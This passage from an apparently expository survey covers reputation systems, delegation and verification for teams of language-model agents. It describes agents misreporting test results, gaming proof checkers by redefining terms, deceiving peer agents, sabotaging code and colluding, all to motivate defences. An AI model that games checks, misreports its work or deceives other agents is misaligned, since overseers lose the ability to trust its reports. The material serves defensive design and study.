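Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on simulated networks with 63 good members, three of them pre-trusted. They added malicious members that sent only fake files and gave each other high ratings. When 40% of the members were malicious, about 87% of downloads were fake if members chose their sources at random and about 10% if they used EigenTrust. Much of that 10% was honest error, because the good members were set to send a bad file 5% of the time. The simulations assume that the scores are computed correctly. In the full design, several members compute each score and settle disagreements by majority vote, and a coalition of more than 40% of the network could influence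 the result.

The simulations also showed that when members always picked the source with the highest score, one member ended up handling almost every request it could answer. Kamvar and colleagues instead had members choose at random, with better odds for higher scores, and reserved a 10% chance for sources with a score of zero so that newcomers could prove themselves.

### TRAVOS and FIRE

EigenTrust assumes that an agent that does good work also gives honest ratings. But a coding agent can write excellent code and approve everyone else's without reading it. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) evaluates an agent's reports about others separately from its work.

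TRAVOS starts with the beta score and adds a confidence level, the probability that the agent's true reliability lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.1, a single success gives an estimate of 0.67 with 27% confidence. Eight successes and two failures give 0.75 with 58% confidence. If the confidence is too low, the agent making the estimate asks others how many successes and failures they have seen.

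It then has to decide how much to believe them. Suppose a source's figures put an agent's reliability at 0.7. TRAVOS looks up the earlier occasions on which this source gave a figure between 0.6 and 0.8, and checks how those jobs turned out. If 7 out of 10 went well, the source's estimated accuracy is 0.54. If only 2 out of 10 did, it is 0.006. TRAVOS uses this number to pull the report towards 0.5, the value for no information:

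0.5 + 0.54 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.61 for the first source, and

0.5 + 0.006 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.50 for the second.

It also counts a doubtful report as fewer interactions than the source claims. Otherwise a source could outweigh all other evidence by claiming enough interactions. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, an estimate based on about 800 interactions falls from 0.66 to 0.51 when one report of about 10,000 interactions, half of them failures, is added at full weight.

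Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 service providers and 20 sources of reports. They compared it with an extended version of the beta system that ignores reports far from the average. Some sources lied by inverting their findings, so they reported a reliability of 0.9 as 0.1. TRAVOS was at least as accurate as the beta system when sources lied this way, and it improved as it gained experience of each source. But when all 20 sources lied, both systems did worse than assuming a reliability of 0.5 for every provider. Even when only half lied, an agent that had dealt with each source just ten times was sometimes better off relying only on its own experience of the providers.

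FIRE, a model that Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt published in the same year, draws on more kinds of evidence. It combines an agent's own experience, rules about roles (for instance, that agents with the same owner usually serve each other well), reports from witnesses, and references that the agent being assessed has collected from past clients. The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to plentiful and consistent evidence. References help when two agents have no acquaintances in common, but an agent can show only its best ones.

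### New names and fake crowds

Each of these scores is tied to a name, and Jøsang and Ismail assume that agents can't change their names. If they can, the agent that scored 0.25 for security reviews can leave and return under a new name with a score of 0.5, which is called whitewashing.

Giving newcomers the lowest possible score keeps agents from escaping a bad reputation by changing names, but it also penalizes honest newcomers. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick used game theory to show that when players can change names freely, newcomers have to accept poor treatment until they have proved themselves, and no other stable arrangement does much better. They consider two remedies. One is an entry fee, which makes a new name expensive but also keeps out honest newcomers who can't afford it. The other is a name that each participant can obtain only once,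 which requires someone to issue the names.

Names that are easy to create also allow Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many identities. The plain beta formula adds up ratings, so a hundred fake clients count as much as a hundred real ones. In EigenTrust, an attacker can fill the group of unknown members with thousands of fakes, send one bad file from each, and then abandon the name. Honest newcomers are then almost never chosen. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each newcomer solve a puzzle that computers can't solve, such as reading distorted text. That won't work for a network of software agents, because the honest members are also computers.

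Other barriers to entry have limits too. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers networks with no central authority to issue identities. Members can test newcomers by making them use up some resource, such as computing time, but an attacker with ten times the resources of an ordinary member can pass as ten members. If the tests don't all happen at once, the attacker can reuse the same machines to pass as any number of members. Requiring existing members to vouch for newcomers also fails once the attacker has enough accepted identities to meet the requirement, because those identities can vouch for as many more as the attacker likes. A coordinator inside one company can solve the problem more easily by issuing all the identities itself.

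In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Cheng and Friedman proved that no way of computing reputation can resist fake identities if it looks only at the pattern of ratings and treats all participants alike. An attacker can build a fake copy of the entire network, including a counterpart of the member with the highest score. The counterpart has the same pattern of ratings around it as the original, so it must get the same score.

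The solution is to measure reputation from a fixed starting point that the attacker can't copy, such as the coordinator. One method that works is maximum flow, which treats each rating as the capacity of a pipe and calculates how much could flow from the coordinator to each agent. If the coordinator gives A a rating of 10, A gives C a rating of 3, and no other honest agent has rated C, then C's reputation is 3. If C creates a hundred fake agents that give it perfect ratings, its reputation is still 3, because no more than 3 can flow in from honest agents.

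This is vouching with a limit on how much each agent can vouch for. It protects scores but not votes, because each of C's hundred fakes can also have a reputation of 3. A fixed starting point alone is not enough. EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers provide one, but C still doubled its score with a single fake.

### Collusion and patient cheats

Real participants can also conspire. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by rating each other favourably and by making honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

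To counter friends who rate each other, Jøsang and Ismail give less weight to ratings from agents with weak reputations, so a rating from an agent with no record counts for nothing. But conspirators can divide the work. Kamvar and colleagues simulated "spies", who share only good files and use the reputation they earn to recommend accomplices who share only fakes. For every 500 or so good files they supplied, the conspirators got about 5,000 fakes through. When each malicious member instead shared both good files and fakes, supplying the same number of good files got only about 2,500 fakes through. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues likewise found that EigenTrust does poorly against an attack by two kinds of malicious peers working together.

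TRAVOS handles spies better because it judges sources by whether their recommendations turn out well. A spy's good files would not protect its reputation as a recommender. But the coordinator has to follow some bad recommendations before it learns that a source is unreliable.

An agent can exploit a reputation system without accomplices by behaving well until the stakes are high. In another simulation, 20 of 73 members were malicious and sent good files some of the time to keep up their scores. They did the most damage when half of their files were good, and 28% of all downloads were then fake. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust doesn't deal with a member that sends one infected file in every hundred. The beta score doesn't either, since such a member would still score 0.98 after 99 successes and one failure.

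One reply is to give more weight to results from valuable tasks, as Jøsang and Ismail allow. An agent that has done 50 trivial tasks without a mistake would normally score 0.98. If each trivial task counts as one-fiftieth of a valuable one, the agent scores 0.67, the same as after one success at a valuable task.

Another approach is to take a deposit, which the agent or its owner loses if someone catches the agent cheating. Deposits do nothing about honest errors, and they deter cheating only if the deposit multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain from cheating. If half of all cheats get caught, the deposit must be more than twice the possible gain.

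The coordinator can also keep checking when a mistake would cause a large loss. Even at a score of 0.98, the expected loss from trusting the test agent's report is about 12 minutes, while rerunning the tests takes only 10. An agent may also behave well on small jobs until a large one gives it enough to gain from cheating. Its score on small jobs is then weak evidence of how it will behave on a large one, so the largest jobs need a check whatever the agent's record.

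### Agents that can be updated and copied

ElSalamouny (2009) points out that the beta model assumes each agent has a fixed probability of success. Teacy and colleagues admit that TRAVOS makes the same assumption and call it unsafe in many cases. It is especially unsafe for an agent that runs on a language model, because the model's provider can replace the model overnight while the agent keeps its name and score.

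With only a forgetting factor, a coordinator would detect a worse model only after it had failed several times. A coordinator that knows when the model, instructions or tools have changed can discount the old record immediately. For example, an agent with 80 successes and 2 failures has a score of 0.96. If the coordinator keeps only a tenth of that record after an update, the score falls to 0.88. Three failures in a row would then lower it to 0.68, compared with 0.93 if the coordinator had kept the full record.

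Software agents are also easy to copy, which makes Sybil attacks easy but can benefit honest systems. If ten copies of an agent use the same model, instructions and tools, the coordinator can pool their results and learn ten times as fast how well that setup does a given kind of task. The coordinator still needs a separate record for each copy, because one may have read a malicious document that the others haven't.

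Copies of one model are much less useful as judges of one another. Jøsang and Ismail's method of adding up ratings assumes that the ratings are independent, but copies tend to make the same mistakes, so praise from ten of them should count for little more than praise from one.

Reputation also does less to encourage good behaviour in AI agents than in people. An eBay seller behaves well partly because future sales depend on their reputation. A language-model agent may remember nothing from one job to the next, in which case it can't learn from a bad score. The score can still help the coordinator predict what the agent will do, and it may give the agent's owner a reason to fix it.

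All of these methods need to know which jobs succeeded, and for language-model agents that is often unclear because many of their failures produce no error message. Suppose an agent fails 30 jobs out of 100 and the coordinator notices only a quarter of the failures. The coordinator will then record a success rate of 92.5%, when the true rate is 70%. Collecting more data in the same way will only make it more confident in the wrong rate.

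*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a framework that records how each result was checked. Each agent has a separate "reputation card" for each kind of task, such as debugging or security auditing. Each entry gives the outcome, the date, the method of checking and the strength of that method. An automated test counts for more than a scan of the code, and a review by an expert looking for faults counts for more than either. Recent results also count for more than old ones.

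AgentReputation gives the example of a security audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. One agent has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only 10 security tasks, which automated scanners checked. A newer agent has done 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, and experts reviewed the audits. A system with one overall score would probably choose the first agent. AgentReputation ignores the debugging tasks and favours the second. It can still consider the first agent, but would require a larger deposit or start it on less risky security work.

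Ignoring the debugging record completely may go too far, since an agent that is good at finding bugs probably has some skill at finding security holes. A coordinator could give related work a little weight, at least until the agent has a record on the new task.

Chishti and colleagues present the framework as a design and report no experiments with it. They suggest keeping proofs of the records on a blockchain so that no single operator can delete them, an idea related to the public reputation registries that some agent systems already use. But a permanent record can still contain a false rating. An agent can also learn to pass a familiar test without being good at the job, or conspire with whoever checks its work, so Chishti and colleagues recommend generating new tests for each evaluation and assigning checkers at random. They leave open how to quantify the strength of a check, and without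 that number the coordinator can't work out how many passed tests are worth one expert review.

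## Protocols for assigning a task, checking the result and withdrawing authority

A reputation score helps a coordinator choose an agent, but the coordinator also needs procedures for offering a task, checking the result and taking the task away. Computer scientists worked out many of these procedures long before language models. Most reduce how much the coordinator has to rely on an agent's claims about itself.

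### Announcing a task and choosing a bidder

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described how a network of processors can share out work without a permanent leader. A processor with a task to give away acts as its manager, and the processor that takes it on is the contractor. A processor can manage some tasks while working as a contractor on others. Each task goes through four steps:

1. **Announcement.** The manager sends out a short description of the task, the requirements for bidders, the information that a bid should contain and a deadline.
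2. **Bid.** An idle processor that meets the requirements ranks the announcements it has received and bids on the one that suits it best.
3. **Award.** The manager ranks the bids. It can award the task as soon as a bid is good enough, without waiting for the deadline.
4. **Report.** The contractor sends interim results if the manager wants them, and then a final report. It can also split the task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of those parts.

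Smith's example is a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic. A manager asks for bids from processors in its area that have sensors. Each bid lists the bidder's position and sensors, and the manager picks a group of bidders that covers the area.

If a contractor fails, the manager announces the task again. If no bids arrive, the manager can ask every processor to reply immediately, saying whether it is busy, is ineligible or ranks other tasks higher. The manager then uses the replies to decide whether to wait or relax the requirements.

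The protocol is weak because bidders describe themselves. This did little harm in Smith's network, where the processors were all working on the same problem and a bid was a list of sensors. But suppose the coordinator in the release example announces a security review and an agent bids as "an expert in payment security". The protocol has no step for checking this, so an agent that exaggerates will win work from an honest one. Published capability descriptions have the same problem. The coordinator can use the bid for facts that are easy to confirm, such as which tools the agent has, and judge skill from its own records. An agent that has done only two of its ten security reviews well should not get the job, whatever it claims in its bid.

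### Passing on part of a permission

A contractor also needs permission to do its task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero propose in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that an agent delegating part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part requires. Permissions can limit amounts and times as well as tools. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a user lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission expires. Under Tomašev and colleagues' rule, that agent could let a helper trade up to $5,000 in the same period, but not $60,000.

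*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) defines when one grant of authority is no larger than another. Among other conditions, the first grant must cover no additional resources, allow no additional effects and expire no later than the second. Permission to change the test servers until 5 p.m. is therefore smaller than permission to change the test and live servers until 6 p.m. Permission to change the live servers until 5 p.m. is neither larger nor smaller than permission to change the test servers until 6 p.m., so an agent that holds one can't hand out the other.

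Suppose the test agent in the release example gives 100 of the 400 tests to a helper. The helper should be able to write only those 100 results. An attacker who takes over the helper can then falsify those results but not the other 300. Narrow permissions limit the damage from false reports but don't prevent them.

### Responsibility along a chain

Suppose agent A gives a task to agent B, which gives part of it to agent C. A often cannot watch C. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check C's work, sign a report on it and send the report to A along with its own work. A then checks B's work and confirms that B checked C's. If C's mistake causes a loss, A holds B responsible, and B can make its own claim against C.

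In a long chain of delegation, the user may not know who is doing the work at the end of it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. They also recommend that an agent delegate a task only if someone can verify the result, and that it keep splitting a task that is too hard to verify until each part can be checked.

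Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments on these proposals. B's signature proves that B vouched for C's work, but B may never have looked at it. They suggest having a trusted third party certify B's checking process, but A then has to trust the certifier. When a task is split, parts that each pass their own check may not work together. For example, the packaging agent could build a perfect package from the wrong version of the code. An agent also has no money of its own, so accepting "full responsibility" means little unless its owner will pay or the agent has posted a deposit.

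### Checking a result without the agent's help

The strongest check is to test the work itself instead of relying on the agent's report. This is easiest in mathematics, where an agent can write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that rewrite their own code. Such an agent could easily rewrite itself to report success every time, so a separate program that the agents can't change checks their work. It ignores the reported status and runs Lean on the original statement and the agent's proof. It rejects proofs that use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step, and commands that could swap in a different theorem. Over 15 rounds of rewriting, the share of unseen problems that the best agent solved rose from 12.7% to 45.1%. Exaggerated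 reports can't explain the increase, because only verified proofs counted.

Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement it is given, which may not be the statement the user wanted. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) gives an example involving the term "IsGreatest", which normally means that a number belongs to a set and that no member is larger. If an agent redefines the term to mean only that the number belongs to the set, it can "prove" that 3 is the greatest number from 1 to 10. The theorem looks the same as before, and Lean accepts the proof.

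Lwin's system checks for such tricks by comparing the statement with a protected copy, rejecting redefinitions and listing the assumptions behind the proof. A second agent then reviews the proof without seeing the first agent's working. The system also computes a digest of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits it. Lean's result and the reviewer's approval must both match the digest of the final submission, so the first agent can't get one proof approved and submit another.

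In a single run on 672 competition problems, the system accepted a proof for every problem. The average cost was $4.72 per problem, including $1.20 for the reviewer. Ten of the accepted proofs needed a second round of review. With this system, GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort met the benchmark's own rules on all 100 software-verification tasks, but only 88 of its proofs met Lwin's stricter rule on assumptions. A proof can fail that rule because it builds on earlier results in the same project that were never fully proved.

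Even these checks can't show that the protected statement expresses what its author meant. The reviewer might notice a mistake, but it is also a language model and may miss the same things the first agent missed.

In the release example, the coordinator can rerun all 400 tests on a clean copy of the code. It should use the original test files, since an agent could have deleted the three failing tests and truthfully reported that the remaining tests pass. Even if all 400 tests pass, customers' payments could still fail in a way that no test covers.

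### Finding the first step where two workers disagree

Checking a long computation by rerunning it may take as much work as the original run. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, present a method that takes less work for the client. The client gives the same program to several workers and is guaranteed to find the correct answer if at least one of them is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest.

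Suppose two workers run a program with a million steps. They start from the same state and report different results. A referee, which can be the client, settles the dispute as follows:

1. It asks both workers for a digest of the program's complete state after step 500,000.
2. If the digests match, the workers first disagreed somewhere in the second half. If the digests differ, they first disagreed in the first half.
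3. It repeats the question at the midpoint of the half that remains, and continues until one step is left.
4. It carries out that step itself and sees which worker got it wrong.

Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so about 20 rounds are enough for a million steps (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). A dishonest worker can lie about any of the digests, but this only changes which step the referee examines. The worker's account starts from the correct state and ends with a wrong result, so it must contain a wrong step.

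The method works only if honest workers always get identical results. Computers round numbers at each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps four digits. If it starts with 1000 and adds 0.4 twice, it rounds back to 1000 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1000.8 rounds to 1001. Two honest workers with different hardware could disagree in this way, and the referee would conclude that one of them had cheated.

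*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem for neural networks by forcing every machine to do the arithmetic in the same order. This made a small Llama language model take about 60% longer on a high-end graphics processor, and training the same model took 374% longer on an older processor. The client must also pay at least two workers. A cryptographic proof that a computation was correct needs only one worker, but according to the paper, producing the proof costs at least 10,000 times as much as the computation.

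If all the workers give the same wrong answer, the client accepts it because there is no dispute. The method checks only whether a worker ran the program correctly, so it could prove that a particular model wrote a security review, but not that the review is right. If two agents write their own reviews, there is no common program to compare step by step.

Test runs suit the method much better. Suppose the coordinator asks two agents to run the 400 tests, and one reports 400 passes while the other reports 397. If the tests don't affect each other, the coordinator can compare the two lists and rerun one test on which they differ. If that test fails, the first agent's report is false. If at least one agent is honest, the coordinator can then accept the second agent's list. A test that passes and fails unpredictably would defeat this method, because two honest agents could report different results.

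### Spot checks and cited evidence

With only one worker, the coordinator can recheck a random sample of its results. If *m* of *n* results are false, a sample of *k* misses all of them with probability

C(*n* − *m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is again the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. With three false results among 400, a sample of 40 misses all three 73% of the time. The coordinator would have to rerun 253 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 40 of the 400 results are false, however, the same sample of 40 misses them all only about 1% of the time. Spot checks are therefore good at catching an agent that made up much of its report, but poor at finding a few bad results.

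The coordinator should choose the sample after the agent has submitted its results, because otherwise the agent could do only the work it expects the coordinator to check. Arun and colleagues describe an earlier method that verifies a neural network's training by rerunning the parts with the largest changes. A cheat can predict which parts such a method will check, and researchers have found practical attacks on methods of this kind.

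The easiest check is to have the agent cite evidence for each claim, such as a line in a log, which the coordinator then looks up. This catches unsupported claims, but it can miss omissions because the agent chooses what to cite. For example, a log of 397 passing tests seems to support "all tests pass" unless the coordinator knows there should be 400. The log should also come from a program that the agent can't edit and include a digest of the code, so that the coordinator can confirm it isn't from an earlier version.

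### Logs that agents can't secretly rewrite

After finding a false claim, the coordinator needs to know who made it and what that agent knew at the time. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, describe a system in which each participant logs every message it sends or receives. Each log entry includes a digest that depends on the previous one:

digest of entry *k* = H(digest of entry *k* − 1, contents of entry *k*),

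where H is the function that computes digests. If a participant changes entry 12, the digests of entry 12 and every later entry change too. Participants also sign their latest digest and attach it to each message and each acknowledgement. If one of them later rewrites its log, the new digests won't match the ones it has signed.

A participant could keep two logs and show different ones to different people. To detect this, everyone who receives a signed digest forwards it to the sender's witnesses, who are other participants assigned to check that sender. If the digests don't all match a single log, the witnesses have proof that the sender cheated.

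The witnesses also replay the log by giving a correct copy of the participant's software the same inputs and comparing its outputs with those in the log. Any difference *exposes* the participant as faulty, and anyone can verify the evidence. A participant that fails to answer is only *suspected*. The others can refuse to deal with it until a response clears it. No correct participant can be exposed or remain suspected forever, so PeerReview does not permanently expel an honest machine for being slow.

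Each faulty participant needs at least one honest witness. If up to 10% of 1,000 participants are faulty, guaranteeing this takes 100 witnesses per participant. If the designers accept a 0.1% chance that at least one participant has only faulty witnesses, six per participant are enough, according to the formula from Haeberlen and colleagues.

PeerReview finds faults only after they have affected someone, so Haeberlen and colleagues warn that it isn't enough by itself to guard against irreversible mistakes. It also can't detect false information from outside the system. If a faulty weather station reported a light breeze as a gale, its log would look fine.

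Replay also needs deterministic software, as PBFT does, so it doesn't work directly on language models. A coordinator could treat the model's answers as inputs and replay only the ordinary code around it. The coordinator could then check whether the agent sent what the model wrote and stayed within its permissions, but not whether the model's answer was reasonable.

A log would still be useful in the release example. It might contain the test program's output, with three failures, followed by the test agent's signed message that all tests pass. This would show that the agent had received the correct results and misreported them, so the coordinator could lower the test agent's score and leave the packaging agent's unchanged.

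### The social harness

Agents with different owners have no common coordinator to set the rules. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of such agents, in which a professor's agent had to agree on meeting times with the agents of up to seven students or teaching assistants. Some groups used GPT-5.4 for every agent, and others used Claude Opus 4.8 for one agent, usually the professor's. The researchers ran each honest setup ten times, so the percentages are rough.

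Even honest agents did badly. When agents kept a separate memory for each conversation, the mixed groups never arranged a meeting with three or more assistants, because the professor's agent couldn't combine their replies. When each agent used one memory for all its conversations, the success rate with seven assistants rose from 0% to 90%. In the GPT-5.4 groups, the professor's agent and a single student's agent exchanged an average of 162 messages to book one meeting, and they often kept sending acknowledgements and pleasantries after booking it.

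With group messaging and three assistants, the GPT-5.4 agents booked the meeting in 90% of honest runs, but in none of the runs where one assistant's agent kept making excuses. In another experiment, an agent falsely claimed that an existing appointment had been cancelled. The deception worked in every run between GPT-5.4 agents and in 20–30% of runs with the mixed models, but the researchers had refined it on GPT-5.4. Some agents acted on the claim even after noting that nobody had verified it.

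Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", a layer of software that would manage an agent's dealings with other people's agents. It has five parts:

| Layer | What it provides | Problems it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Signatures that show who sent a message and on whose behalf | Impersonation, fake identities |
| 2. Communication | Reliable group messages and an agreed order of speaking | Agents talking over one another |
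| 3. Personal firewall | Checks on whether a message is valid and the sender has the authority to make its claims | Unverified claims, threats |
| 4. Shared norms | Rules for the task, such as how many people must be available | Stalling, endless acknowledgements |
| 5. Institutions | Signed records of conversations, investigations and penalties | Deception and collusion that one agent can't detect alone |

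The experiments are good evidence of the problems, but they don't test the harness. Chugh and colleagues also haven't yet measured how much the harness would slow agents down by making them take turns and checking every message.

The fourth layer is useful even when one company owns all the agents. In the release example, a rule could require approval from the test and security agents and give the documentation agent one day to object, so the documentation agent could delay the release by at most a day.

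### Leases and fencing tokens

Smith's protocol includes a termination message that ends a contract and all its subcontracts, but only if the contractor receives and obeys it. A lease is a permission that expires after a set time, so it ends without the contractor's cooperation. In *Token Coherence* (2026), for example, an agent that wants to edit a shared document gets a 30-second lease by default. If it hasn't submitted a new version by then, the system goes back to the last saved version and lets another agent edit. There is no exact rule for choosing the time limit. A short lease interrupts slow agents, while a long one keeps other agents waiting after a crash.

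The expiry of a lease doesn't stop an agent that is already running. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that gets a lease to change a file, then freezes until after the lease has expired. When the program resumes, it still writes to the file, and its out-of-date change can corrupt the data. Checking the time before writing doesn't solve the problem, since the program could freeze between the check and the write. A language-model agent could make the same error if its lease expires while it waits for a slow reply from its model.

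The solution is a fencing token, a number that increases with each new grant of authority. An agent must include its number with every write, and the resource rejects any number lower than the highest it has seen. In the release example, this could work as follows:

1. The coordinator gives the deployment agent number 33.
2. The agent stops responding. The coordinator tells the server that the current number is now 34 and gives that number to a replacement.
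3. The replacement deploys the corrected version.
4. The first agent wakes up and tries to deploy the broken version with number 33. The server rejects it.

In step 2, the coordinator should send the new number directly to the server. If the server received it only with the replacement's first write, it could still accept writes from the old agent until then. The coordinator can also raise the number without assigning it to any agent, which blocks a quarantined agent even when there is no replacement. The quarantined agent may still be running and may have no record that it has lost its authority. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the same rule for software agents and adds that the record of who holds authority must survive if the agents crash.

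The server has to check the numbers, but many outside services, such as a bank's payment system, cannot. The coordinator can route all requests through its own program, which checks each request's number before passing it on. That program must be the only one with the bank's password.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that a token also can't undo an action already taken. Suppose the old agent issued a customer's refund just before it froze. Its replacement has a higher number and might issue the refund again, so it should check the payment record first. Restarting an agent from a saved state can cause a similar problem. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, the restarted agent may word its request slightly differently, and the receiving service then treats the request as new.

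Blocking an agent's writes doesn't fully quarantine it, because it may still be able to read private data or send messages to other agents. The coordinator also needs to cancel the agent's passwords and access keys, and any permissions it passed on to helpers. *Always-On Agents* found almost no research on retiring such credentials once they are no longer needed.

The test agent's false report also remains in circulation after the agent is quarantined. The signed logs show which agents received the report, so the coordinator can withdraw the package and recheck any other work that relied on the report.

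## Experiments that put a faulty agent into a team

A false report can do damage before anyone quarantines the agent that wrote it. To measure that damage, researchers put a faulty agent into a team and compare the team's results with and without it. They can then change the team's structure and see whether the faulty agent does less damage.

### Chains, groups of equals and hierarchies

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; first posted August 2024) was the first broad comparison of this kind. It covered six existing systems: two chains ("linear"), two groups of peers ("flat") and two hierarchies, in which a higher-level agent directs or judges agents that also talk to each other. The teams had two to five agents and ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, both far weaker than current models. The tasks were writing short programs,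 solving trick arithmetic problems, translating sentences and judging which of two answers was better.

The researchers used two methods to make one agent faulty at a time. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite the agent's instructions so that it still does its job but adds errors that are hard to spot. AutoInject alters the agent's messages, not its instructions, by default replacing a fifth of the lines or sentences in each message.

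Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones. The three structures ranked in the same order for both models and both methods. The sizes of the drops are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives different figures for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods. Performance fell most in programming, by an average of 22.6%, and least in translation, by 4.7%.

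Huang and colleagues think the hierarchical systems did well because the higher-level agent sees several answers to the same problem and can pick a good one. But in both hierarchical systems the faulty agent was a worker, so the 5.5% applies only to teams whose higher-level agent is not faulty.

The paper also tests two remedies. The "Challenger" adds a line to every agent's instructions telling it to dispute work that looks wrong. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that intercepts each message and corrects it. In a three-agent programming chain, an AutoTransform agent cut the success rate from 76.2% to 43.3%. The Challenger raised it to 70.7% and the Inspector to 74.4%. Together they raised it to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

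In individual runs on all six systems, the other agents accepted faulty code because of a comment saying that a bug had been corrected. In other runs, the inserted error helped because a second agent noticed it and asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed an older mistake at the same time.

### Is the chain itself the problem?

McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, suspected that chains did badly because no agent at the end could repair the work. They built a programming chain in which a tester could write a report but not change the code, and told the programming agent to insert subtle bugs. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model, the sabotage reduced the success rate on 164 short problems from 97.6% to 43.9%. When they added a final "fixer" agent that received the tester's report, the success rate rose to 97.0%, even with the saboteur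 still in place.

Sabotage did not reduce the smallest Qwen model's performance, because the model wrote poor code with or without the malicious instructions. Larger models were better at both sabotage and repairing it. The experiment tested no models above 27 billion parameters, and the saboteur never tried to deceive the fixer.

A second route for information can help as much as a final check. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept all the agents honest but dropped, delayed or altered the messages between them. Over nearly 16,000 damaged runs, the chain succeeded 3.3% of the time, the hierarchy 3.2% and the flat team 53.0%. The flat team was the same chain with an extra line from the worker straight to the agent making the final decision. The hierarchy was one supervisor with one worker, so the supervisor had no second answer to compare. Huang and colleagues use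 these labels differently, which is why the two sets of results seem to contradict each other.

The extra route explains nearly all the difference. When the damage came after the worker had sent its evidence down both routes, and the message on the main route was lost, the flat team's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others'. When the damage came earlier, the gap was under one point. The researchers had deliberately protected the second route, and in a smaller test that damaged both routes, none of 18 runs succeeded. Resending corrupted evidence didn't help either, and the team had to fetch the evidence again from its source.

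Adding connections between agents can help or hurt a team. *ResMAS* (2026) found that teams usually became more resilient as they gained agents and links. But links carry errors as well as corrections. *From Spark to Fire* planted an error in a team's first agent and modelled how repeated exposure spreads it. If an agent has a 20% chance of accepting a false claim from any one neighbour, and the chances are independent, hearing it from three neighbours raises the chance to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Whether a new link helps depends on whether it brings independent evidence or repeats the same claim.

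### Errors that nobody planted

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured the errors that teams make on their own. They ran 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave single agents and teams the same computing budget. In the "independent" teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the "centralised" teams, a coordinator handed out work and checked the results.

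Compared with a single agent, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, teams of peers that debated 7.8 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often teams failed. Kim and colleagues put the ratio for failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, independent teams 63.0% and centralised teams 53.7%.

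The coordinator prevented most of the harm from using several agents, but the team did no better overall than a single agent and took 3.8 times as many turns. Results varied widely by task. Centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions, and 50% worse on a planning game in which each step depended on the last.

The study is weaker evidence about why this happens, because the error measure had no significant effect of its own on success once the researchers accounted for other differences between the teams, such as efficiency. Errors also remain, as expected, when nothing compares the answers, so a fairer comparison for the coordinator would have been independent agents with a simple majority vote.

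### One agent that never changes its mind

A faulty agent can also do harm by arguing. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that keeps defending a wrong answer until the others accept it, without hacking them or changing their instructions. In a press release about the work, idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini gives the example of a company that sets up its agent to steer a shared network's decisions in the company's favour.

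The researchers describe the discussion with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to explain how people's opinions change in a group. In each round, agent *i* updates its belief *b*ᵢ as follows:

new *b*ᵢ = *γ*ᵢ*s*ᵢ + (1 − *γ*ᵢ)*α*ᵢ*b*ᵢ + (1 − *γ*ᵢ)(1 − *α*ᵢ)(*w*ᵢ₁*b*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*b*₂ + …).

The first term is the pull of the agent's original opinion, *s*ᵢ. Its strength, *γ*ᵢ, is the agent's stubbornness. The second term is the pull of the agent's current belief, and *α*ᵢ is the agent's resistance to its peers. The last term is the average belief of the agent's neighbours, where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight agent *i* gives to neighbour *j*. The weights add up to 1.

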